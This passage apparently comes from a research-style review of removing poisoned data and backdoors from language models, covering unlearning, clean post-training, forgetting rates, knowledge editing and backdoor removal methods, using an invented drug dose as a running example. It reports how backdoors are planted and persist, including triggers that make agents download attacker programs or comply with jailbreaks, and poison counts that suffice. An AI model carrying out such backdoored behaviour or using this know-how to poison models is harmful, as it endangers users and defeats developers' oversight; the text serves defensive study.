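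In one version of the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, NPO restored 73% of the facts that the false passages had overwritten, while ascent restored 21% and replaced another 66% with new wrong answers. Ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that had still been right, compared with 4% for NPO. The two methods would have scored much closer together, at 88% and 94%, on a test that only checked whether the model had stopped giving the false answers.

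Accuracy reached 48.2% instead of 38.0% when the researchers applied ascent to only the false facts, without the surrounding material. For the orvalin pages, this would mean applying it to the sentences that give the dose instead of the whole leaflets.

These results are the best evidence that subtraction can work in a language model of useful size, but the test was easier than the orvalin case in two ways. Llama-3 had learned the correct facts in pretraining, and the false ones came later, in a short extra stage that trained only a small set of added weights. NPO restored knowledge that was still in the model. It did best on the kinds of facts that the original model had learned well, such as citizenship, and rarely restored causes of death or awards. A model pretrained on the true and false doses of orvalin together may have no earlier correct answer to restore.

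The developer in this experiment could also have gone back to a checkpoint saved before training on the false passages, which would have been easier. The researchers chose the settings for each method by testing it on a tenth of the facts, so they needed some correct answers to get these results.

NPO failed when the damage was less specific. Rezaei and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people, so a passage about someone called John became one about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. After unlearning, it was between 28.4% and 32.4%, depending on the method.

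Good answers right after unlearning don't prove that the bad material is gone, either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress the material without erasing it, and that it can return after harmless fine-tuning.

### Methods that claim to do better

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reports that gradient ascent can work on summarisation models if the developer limits it carefully. After finding about 1,000 poisoned records, the researchers ran at most 50 steps of ascent at one-tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Every ten steps, they scored the model's summaries on 500 clean examples and went back to the previous checkpoint if the score had fallen below 95% of its original value. The repair took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

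The score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a good reference summary, fell by less than 0.006. This shows that ascent doesn't have to badly damage a model, but by itself it doesn't show that the repaired model behaves like a retrained one. The method also works only if the poisoned records are distinct enough for the model to get worse on them without getting worse on the rest. That may be true of a conspicuous attack on summaries, but it may not be true of false leaflets about orvalin, which share most of their wording with true ones.

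*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a method can succeed in one study and fail in another. It sorts corrupted data by how much the bad records have in common. A backdoor is at one end, since every poisoned image has the same trigger and false label. Random labelling mistakes are at the other, and two swapped classes are in between.

Dampening methods such as SSD suit backdoors because a few neurons may be mostly responsible for recognising a trigger. Random mistakes have no shared pattern, so their effects are spread through the network, and shrinking a few weights removes only some of them. Schoepf and colleagues found that Potion, an improved version of SSD, did very well on triggers and failed badly on random mistakes. A method that confines the quirks of individual records to separate neurons did well on random mistakes but poorly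 on triggers.

A method called REM adds new neurons to the trained model. It first removes as much of the corruption as it can from the original network, using only the known bad records. It then trains on the remaining data in a way that steers any leftover corruption into the new neurons, and switches those neurons off. This is meant to help even when the developer has found only part of the corruption. In its creators' tests with two types of network on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, REM was the only method that performed well on all three kinds of corruption.

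That improves on choosing a method and hoping that it suits the attack. But the backdoor in these tests was a visible trigger with a false label, which is easier to unlearn than some other poison. Earlier studies found that SSD and its variants could remove such triggers, at least in part. When Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD on their noise poison, no setting they chose removed it, and they attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. Schoepf and colleagues did not test REM on Witches' Brew or on language models.

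## Does further training on correct data wash the error out?

Clean fine-tuning needs only good records, not the list of bad ones that most unlearning methods require. It had no effect on the backdoor in the two-weight example, but in real language models it has sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

Developers pretrain every chatbot on web text, then post-train it on a smaller and more carefully checked dataset. If this further training reliably removed planted errors, poisoned web pages would hardly matter. Several research groups have tested whether it does by planting errors in pretraining data and looking for them after post-training.

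### What survives post-training

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to do this with models trained from scratch. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

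They tried four attacks, each in its own set of models:

- **Gibberish.** A trigger makes the model produce random characters.
- **Prompt leaking.** A trigger makes the model repeat its input, which may include confidential instructions.
- **Jailbreaking.** A trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- **False beliefs.** The model gives the attacker's answer to certain comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California or which of two brands makes better printers. There is no trigger.

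The false beliefs are closest to the orvalin case, because they affect anyone who asks. The researchers chose 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons, and wrote 50 versions of each question, using 40 in the poison and keeping ten for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. After both post-training steps, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, on both facts and products. The 7-billion-weight model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and gave wrong areas for both states.

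The dose was very high, however. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison, and is 400 times the share of the orvalin pages in their corpus. The preference that Graf and colleagues planted at 0.001% had mostly disappeared after clean post-training. Their models were smaller, so the two studies differ in more than the dose. Together, though, the studies give little reason to expect a belief planted at a low dose to survive at full strength.

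Prompt leaking and gibberish also survived, and gibberish was the most durable of the four attacks. When the trigger was present, some models responded to every prompt with gibberish, and the attack still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

Jailbreaking didn't persist in the same way. After post-training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers to triggered requests than clean models did. But safety training hadn't fully removed the trigger's effect, since many of the answers were nonsense. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to answer harmful requests coherently, so a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

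An earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), reported a more worrying result. Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in a model from Anthropic's Claude family by fine-tuning it on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, and found that both could outlast standard safety training. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* questions whether a real attacker would have that kind of access, which someone who posts pages on the web does not have.

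In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues combined the weaker attacker with a more dangerous behaviour. They studied an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, with a backdoor that made it download and run a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, then post-trained them in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

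They used two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. For the 4-billion-weight model, the table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command.

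| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who has many chances and needs only one success, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it may be. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

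$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With $p$ at 8%, this is already 93%. For the rare trigger, a $p$ of 0.35% would give the 10.5% in the table. Prompts differ in how often they set off the backdoor, so the average rate for a single try could be higher than these figures, but it can't be much lower.

Before post-training, the backdoor rarely worked because the base model hadn't learned the conversation format that the agent uses. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, which increased the attack success rate. The next two rounds of clean training hardly changed the rate.

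Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After reinforcement learning, they got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. On tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The unpoisoned models never produced it, even with the trigger.

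### Clean data that contradict the error

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of poison. One stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The other gave example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. The table shows results for poison stated as fact. With poison shown as examples, the 4-billion-weight model's final success rate was 3.2% instead of 92.7% for the ordinary trigger, and 0.0% instead of 10.5% for the rare one.

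Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Examples teach the model a way of responding, which clean conversations about similar tasks can replace. A stated fact becomes part of the model's world knowledge. Post-training may teach the agent how to use its tools without correcting that fact, so the agent later acts on it. This would be a problem for the orvalin developer, because a leaflet states a dose as a fact and nothing in post-training concerned orvalin.

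The explanation can't be complete, though, because the false beliefs about Texas and printers took the form of conversations and still outlasted post-training. The clean data didn't contradict those beliefs or the agent's backdoor. Fine-tuning sets contain little about the relative sizes of Texas and California, for example. Safety training, by contrast, consists largely of refusals of harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the jailbreak poison taught.

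Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested more directly whether contradictory training removes a planted behaviour. They trained models to switch from English to German whenever a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training that opposes the planted behaviour. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%, but 1,000 didn't bring it to zero.

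For this repair, the researchers had to know what the backdoor did but not what triggered it. The test can't show whether the model has lost the backdoor or has learned to avoid German altogether. For orvalin, the equivalent would be a model that stops giving doses.

Training on contradicting data may also leave behind something that a later attack can use. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak during supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. They then trained the models on clean preference data about harmless answers, using either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Both methods brought the success rate close to zero at every model size.

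The researchers then poisoned the later stage as well. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on a model without the earlier backdoor, but it made the attack work again in the larger models that had the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Their evidence from DPO is weaker, because poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data succeeded 92.8% of the time even without an earlier backdoor. Splitting the same total between the two stages raised the success rate to 100%.

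The longest experiment suggests that clean training weakens the backdoor. With a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, the later poison could no longer restore the jailbreak. This might reassure a developer with a trustworthy supply of later data, but it should not reassure one that buys preference data from the same contractor that supplied the poisoned examples.

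### How much clean text counts as a lot

Most of these experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a larger corpus protects a model, because an attacker would have to write more pages to reach the same share. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on corpora of different sizes that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

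They measured success by perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the ones before it. A text in which every token has a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

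The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter models were affected just as badly as the smallest ones, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

We can't conclude from this result that 250 false leaflets would change the dose a model gives for orvalin. Models easily learn to produce random text after a trigger, and no clean document contradicts that behaviour. The researchers also tested the models straight after pretraining, without realistic post-training, and say they haven't shown an attack that survives the whole process. More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned documents. In a single run by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents about the rare trigger produced an attack success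 rate of 1.4% in the finished agent, again counting the best of 32 tries.

Research on test questions that accidentally leak into training data appears to contradict the claim that clean text offers no protection. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining text, repeating each between 4 and 144 times, and held back 10,000 similar questions. The difference in accuracy between the two groups shows how much the model gained from having seen the questions. With enough additional clean text, this difference disappeared.

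The two results fit together once the amount of text is compared with the size of the model. Developers often use a rule from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, according to which a given amount of computing power is best spent on about 20 training tokens per weight. A model's training can then be described by the ratio

$$m = \frac{\text{training tokens}}{20 \times \text{number of weights}}$$

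Bordt and colleagues varied $m$, the amount of training text relative to model size. In a model with 124 million weights, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at $m = 2$, but the gain was too small to detect at $m = 15$. More text gave no protection when they kept $m$ at 1 and made the model larger. Four copies raised accuracy by about 6 points with 124 million weights, 11 with 350 million, and 16 with both 774 million and 1.6 billion, even though the largest model had trained on 13 times as much text as the smallest.

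Souly and colleagues kept $m$ between 0.5 and 2, a range in which Bordt and colleagues also found that a small number of copies has a strong effect. Many released models are far above that range. OLMo-7B, an open model with published training data, has an $m$ of 17.5, and Meta's Llama 3 70B has one above 10. Nobody has shown that 250 gibberish documents would be enough for a model trained that long.

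The same ratio complicates a warning from Hu and colleagues. They found that the attack success rate increased with the size of the model and expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest. But all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had a lower $m$:

| Weights | $m$ | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.3 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
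| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 1.25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are success rates after all three post-training stages, with poison stated as fact. The increase could come from size or from having less training per weight, and this experiment can't separate the two. *Sleeper Agents* also reported more persistent backdoors in larger models, which is some evidence that size is the cause. No one has yet tested a model that is much larger than these and has an $m$ of 10.

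### How quickly a model forgets

Those experiments mixed the clean text with the bad. A developer repairing a finished model can only add clean text afterwards, so Bordt and colleagues also measured what happens when the contamination stops. They trained a model with 124 million weights on clean text up to $m = 1$, inserted the test questions between $m = 1$ and $m = 2$, and then continued with clean text only.

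After one more unit of $m$, which is 2.5 billion tokens for this model, accuracy was still higher on questions the model had seen, even those it had seen only four times. After five units, the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

Something similar happened in OLMo-7B. The researchers took a checkpoint from partway through pretraining and trained it on four benchmarks, repeating each question four times, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal pretraining for 25,000 steps, or 13% of the steps left in the original run, which removed 87% of the gain. Two of the benchmarks had no significant difference left, and the other two had a difference of about 2 points.

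The larger model has 5.9 times as many weights as a version of OLMo with about 1.2 billion, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount. So a fixed quantity of clean text, such as a company's standard fine-tuning set, makes a larger model forget less.

The clean text also has to be new. When the researchers repeatedly trained the small model on the same 100 million tokens, its memory of the test questions faded at first and then levelled off above zero. Earlier studies had concluded that models never completely forget some examples, and Bordt and colleagues think those studies reached that conclusion because they reused data in this way. Fine-tuning on clean data often repeats examples too, with several passes over a few thousand of them.

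How bad records are spread through training also matters. Questions whose copies were spread evenly affected the final model more than questions whose copies were concentrated near the end, even though the latter were more recent. Souly and colleagues similarly found that poisoning fine-tuning data worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout. Unfortunately, a corpus in random order spreads its poisoned pages this way.

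Varied wording may also matter. Bordt and colleagues mention several studies, including *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which a model retained a fact only after seeing it in many paraphrases. The 250 orvalin pages contain such paraphrases.

Bordt and colleagues studied test questions repeated word for word, and they warn against applying their results too widely. A model might forget a random string or a unique personal detail at a different rate.

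### A limit from weight decay

Nobody can afford to repeat these experiments on the largest models, so Bordt and colleagues looked for something they could calculate instead. They used weight decay, which gradually shrinks whatever earlier batches added to the weights. After $T$ steps, the weights are

$$w_T = c_0 w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\eta_t\, g_t, \qquad c_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

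Here $w_0$ is the starting weights, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $g_t$ is the gradient from batch $t$ after the training program has rescaled it. The factor $c_t$ is the share of that batch's update that remains in the weights at the end. It falls below a small number $\varepsilon$ once the number of later steps reaches

$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda\,\bar\eta}$$

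where $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate over those steps. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an average learning rate of 0.0003, for example, less than 5% of an update is left after about 100,000 steps.

The researchers continued training their contaminated small model with four values of the weight decay setting $\lambda$. The model forgot faster with stronger weight decay, and in every case its memory of the test questions faded faster than $c_t$. They therefore treat $c_t$ as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models they can't test. By this estimate, by the end of training OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the first 10%, assuming Meta used a $\lambda$ of 0.1.

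This is less reassuring for poison. The factor $c_t$ tracks only the update from the bad batch, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the batch can still influence the model through later updates after $c_t$ has reached zero. They checked the estimate against test questions, which resemble a lot of other text, so later training keeps adjusting the weights involved. Later training may not adjust the weights behind a rare trigger, as in the two-weight example.

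During post-training, weight decay does almost nothing to remove an error. At a learning rate of 0.00005, which Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning, weight decay with $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks the weights by only 0.5% over 1,000 steps. If clean post-training removes an error, it must do so through the gradients of the clean examples.

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor fades. They took Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its pretraining, taught it the switch to German until the trigger worked almost every time, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on the mixture of poisoned and clean data used to plant the backdoor, meaning how many poisoned documents were in a batch and how often such batches came. The backdoor from one mixture faded faster at first than the backdoor from another,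 but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers don't propose a rule.

In another test, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of only poisoned data, then completed its pretraining with 995 clean steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. A backdoor that lost 10 points between step 10 and step 100 would lose another 10 by step 1,000 and 10 more by step 10,000. A developer who saw the fast early drop could therefore underestimate how long the full repair would take.

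The clean steps also helped the attacker by making users less likely to come across the backdoor by accident. Right after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German too. Clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger continued to work.

Enough ordinary data can remove a backdoor, even if none of it contradicts what the backdoor taught. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued training on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how much poison the model had seen. The backdoor came from a short burst of fine-tuning, and the later clean examples greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poison was spread over the whole of pretraining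 and the clean stages were short by comparison.

### The dose of orvalin

The smallest fix the orvalin developer could try is fine-tuning the model on a few hundred examples with the correct dose. Training on examples that contradict the planted behavior worked against the switch to German and most of the jailbreaks. There is no direct evidence that it would work for a false fact, because none of these experiments planted one in pretraining and then trained the model on the true version. The examples would probably correct the answer to a plain question about the dose. It is less certain that they would correct discharge letters and dosing tables, because Tian and Rizoiu's models often answered a direct question correctly but still relied on the false fact elsewhere.

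The developer could also resume pretraining and let the error fade. The cleaned corpus contains 1,750 accurate documents about orvalin, but the model has already trained on them, and forgetting stalled in the small model when its training data repeated. The developer would therefore need a lot of new text, preferably including new pages with the correct dose.

How much further training is needed depends on the model. Bordt and colleagues' small model had forgotten even its most repeated questions after five units of $m$, or 100 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would need 800 billion new tokens, about 5% of the 15 trillion used to train some models of that size. Llama 3 70B, which was reportedly also trained on 15 trillion, would need 7 trillion. That is nearly half the computation needed to train it again from the beginning, and nobody has tested whether it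 would remove a false fact. OLMo-7B lost most of its contamination much sooner, so a developer might be able to stop earlier, but it would have to keep testing the model to know when.

One advantage of resuming pretraining over retraining from scratch is that the developer doesn't have to find all 250 pages in the old corpus, but the developer still has to keep them out of the new text. If the leaflets are still online, or if people have published the model's answers about orvalin, the next crawl will collect the false dose again, and further training will reinforce it.

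## Can an implanted error be edited out, and is it then gone or only hidden?

The orvalin developer could also use knowledge editing, which changes a chosen part of the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. This requires only the false statement and its replacement, so the developer wouldn't have to find the 250 pages in the training data.

### Rewriting one fact

Many editing methods treat some of a model's weight matrices as lookup tables. When the model processes "The correct dose of orvalin is", one of its layers computes a list of numbers, $k$, that represents "orvalin". Multiplying $k$ by the weight matrix $W$ gives a second list, $v$, which makes "50 mg" more likely. The editing program computes a list $v^*$ that would lead to "5 mg" instead, then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$.

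A careless change to $W$ would disturb other facts. Newer methods therefore change it only in directions that those facts don't use. For a single fact, the simplest version is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,\tilde k^{\top}}{\tilde k^{\top} k}$$

where $\tilde k$ is the part of $k$ at right angles to the lists for all the facts that should stay the same.

Suppose $k$ is (1, 1, 0) for a plain question about the dose, (1, 0, 1) for a discharge letter that mentions orvalin, and (1, 0, 0) for an unrelated fact. With $W$ = (20, 30, 30), the question and the letter both give 50, and the unrelated fact gives 20. If $\tilde k$ is (0, 1, 0), the edit changes only the second weight, from 30 to −15. The question now gives 5 and the unrelated fact still gives 20, but the letter still gives 50. In a real network these lists have thousands of entries and may overlap more, so only testing can show how far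 an edit carries over to other contexts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran such tests on AlphaEdit, an editing method of this kind. They worked in the opposite direction from the orvalin developer, planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, and others were absurd, such as a new law of gravity. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit changes one short statement at a time, so they split a long description of each false fact into single sentences and edited them all in.

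They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it. To test the false fact about cakes, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each response matched the true or the false temperature. AlphaEdit did badly on these tasks, often planting one aspect of the false fact without the rest. Correcting one number, such as orvalin's dose, might be easier than planting a whole description.

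Another method worked much better. The researchers had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The resulting models used most of the planted facts in code, indirect reasoning and estimates. The variety mattered, because training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well.

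A developer could use the same method to teach a model the correct dose of orvalin, by fine-tuning it on clean text that contradicts the error. This would use far more text than the few hundred examples in the smallest fix.

The cheapest option is to state the correct dose in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models used facts from a prompt in most tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact to treat the facts in its prompt as true. After this training, facts in the prompt held up better than with prompting alone, but several rounds of objections overturned them more easily than facts planted with 10,000 documents each. A user who insisted on 50 mg might therefore talk the model out of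 the right dose.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know what to edit, because it knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. In 2026, two research groups tested an indirect repair, in which the developer adds its own backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) planted eight backdoors in each of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed its capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers trained copies of each model for 20 steps on web text. For each copy, 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers, followed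 by the normal continuation. This taught the copy to ignore that trigger. They then tested whether the other seven still worked.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also stopped the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, with success rates near 100% after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Training on web text without any triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results. Scores on three benchmarks stayed within about 1.2 points of the scores for the model trained without triggers.

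The effect also occurred with backdoors planted during pretraining rather than in a short burst of training. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, had deliberately planted French and German backdoors this way. In the 8-billion-weight version, removing either one also removed the other. Removing a lowercase backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later weakened both.

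To explain why some removals spread and others don't, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the network on prompts containing a given trigger. If $d_{b,i}$ is the change in part $i$ when they removed backdoor $b$ directly, and $d_{b',i}$ is the change when they removed a different backdoor $b'$, the distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_i \left| d_{b',i} - d_{b,i} \right|$$

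Backdoor $b$ usually stopped working quite suddenly once this distance became small enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.93. But a developer can't use the distance to check a repair, because calculating $d_{b,i}$ requires the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

The triggers were also very similar. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three strange words. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They attribute the weak result to their choice of backdoors, so the test doesn't settle the question. An attacker could also use an ordinary-looking trigger, such as the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

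Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used a wider range of triggers. They worked with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, as an agent that handles files, email and bank transfers. The triggers included the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Plant a backdoor that makes the agent do something harmful, such as deleting a folder, nearly every time the trigger appears.
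2. Plant a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger and action, as a defender who knew nothing about the first one would.
3. Train the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appears.
4. Test the original trigger.

In 115 experiments, the second step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% stayed active and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting. (The paper prints the last three figures without percent signs, but together with the 56% they add up to 100.)

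Rerouting is safe only if the second action is harmless. Huang and colleagues describe the action of the defender's backdoor as harmless, but in their experiments they chose both actions from the same list of harmful ones. A developer copying the method should use a harmless second action.

The third step removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. When the researchers trained the agent simply to continue the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

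Attackers can make this defence less reliable by planting several backdoors. When a model already had two to four, adding another erased each of them only about 36% of the time. The researchers also tested a case where the defender knows one of the original triggers and trains the agent to ignore it. In 52 of 60 tests, the other backdoors then worked less than 5% of the time.

The original backdoor never stayed active when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. This may be partly because the researchers had taught the model to announce each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared the phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, and without it two location triggers might have less in common. Huang and colleagues also used only one model and planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, so the 56% may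 not apply to backdoors planted during pretraining.

### Cutting a direction out of the weights

Once someone has found the trigger, a developer can aim at the backdoor directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, present a method called NEEDLE that does this without further training. It records the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger and averages each group. The difference between the averages, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction $b$. The simplest edit stops a layer from adding anything in that direction:

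$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top} W$$

This edit can make a model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer's output is (1, 1). The edit subtracts the output's component along the backdoor direction, which is 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8). This leaves (0.16, −0.12), so the refusal component falls from 1 to 0.16.

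NEEDLE avoids most of this damage by changing the output only at right angles to refusal:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

The columns of $R$ are four directions that capture differences between refusing and complying. In the example, $u$ is (0, 0.8) and the new output is (1, −0.75). Its component along $b$ is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and its refusal component is still 1. Editing one layer changes the next layer's input, so the program edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift in refusal as it goes.

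Kim and colleagues measured how much each part of the method helps. They used Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and a backdoor that made it insult the user.

| Refusal directions protected | Attack success rate after the edit | Rise in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 14.0 |
| One | 2.0% | 11.6 |
| Four, editing all layers in one step | 3.0% | 7.1 |
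| Four, editing layer by layer (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | 5.8 |

Even with this protection, the edited model complied with noticeably more harmful requests than it had before the edit. A developer who tested only the backdoor would miss this increase.

Across six attacks, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% in Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size. Clean fine-tuning left it at about 69% and 65%. Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts that contained the trigger, which uses the same knowledge as NEEDLE, left it at about 29% and 30%. The only other method to do nearly as well on Gemma reduced the average to 5%, but it also lowered the model's performance on capability tests by almost 15% and raised harmful responses by about 20 points.

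With NEEDLE, harmful responses in Qwen fell by 3.7 points on average, but a single attack produced the whole fall. Over the other five attacks, they rose by about 1.2 points on average. In Gemma, harmful responses rose by an average of 4 points.

The hardest backdoor to remove made the model refuse harmless requests, and it still worked up to 15.5% of the time in Qwen. Because the planted behaviour is a refusal, protecting refusal also protects part of the backdoor. If $b$ lay entirely within the protected directions, $u$ would be zero and the formula would give no edit.

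*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a slightly later method that doesn't need a known trigger. The method first searches the training data for suspicious examples and estimates the trigger from them, then trains the model to give the same answer with and without that trigger. The results are limited to models that sort text into categories.

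This is meant to prevent a failure called trigger shifting. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every story "Sports". Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples lowers the score for "Sports", but each step also raises the score of every other category $j$ in proportion to its current probability $p_j$. The trigger may then produce "Business" instead, and the repair would look successful if the attack success rate counted only "Sports".

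Chapagain and colleagues compared the accuracy of repaired models on text containing the trigger with that of models retrained on clean data. Their method beat the best alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In the worst case, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, a repaired news classifier scored 46.8% and the retrained one 78.5%. They don't claim that the method guarantees deletion, and they leave models that write text to future work.

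None of these backdoor repairs would correct the dose of orvalin, because the false pages have no trigger.

### Retraining on some facts to bring back others

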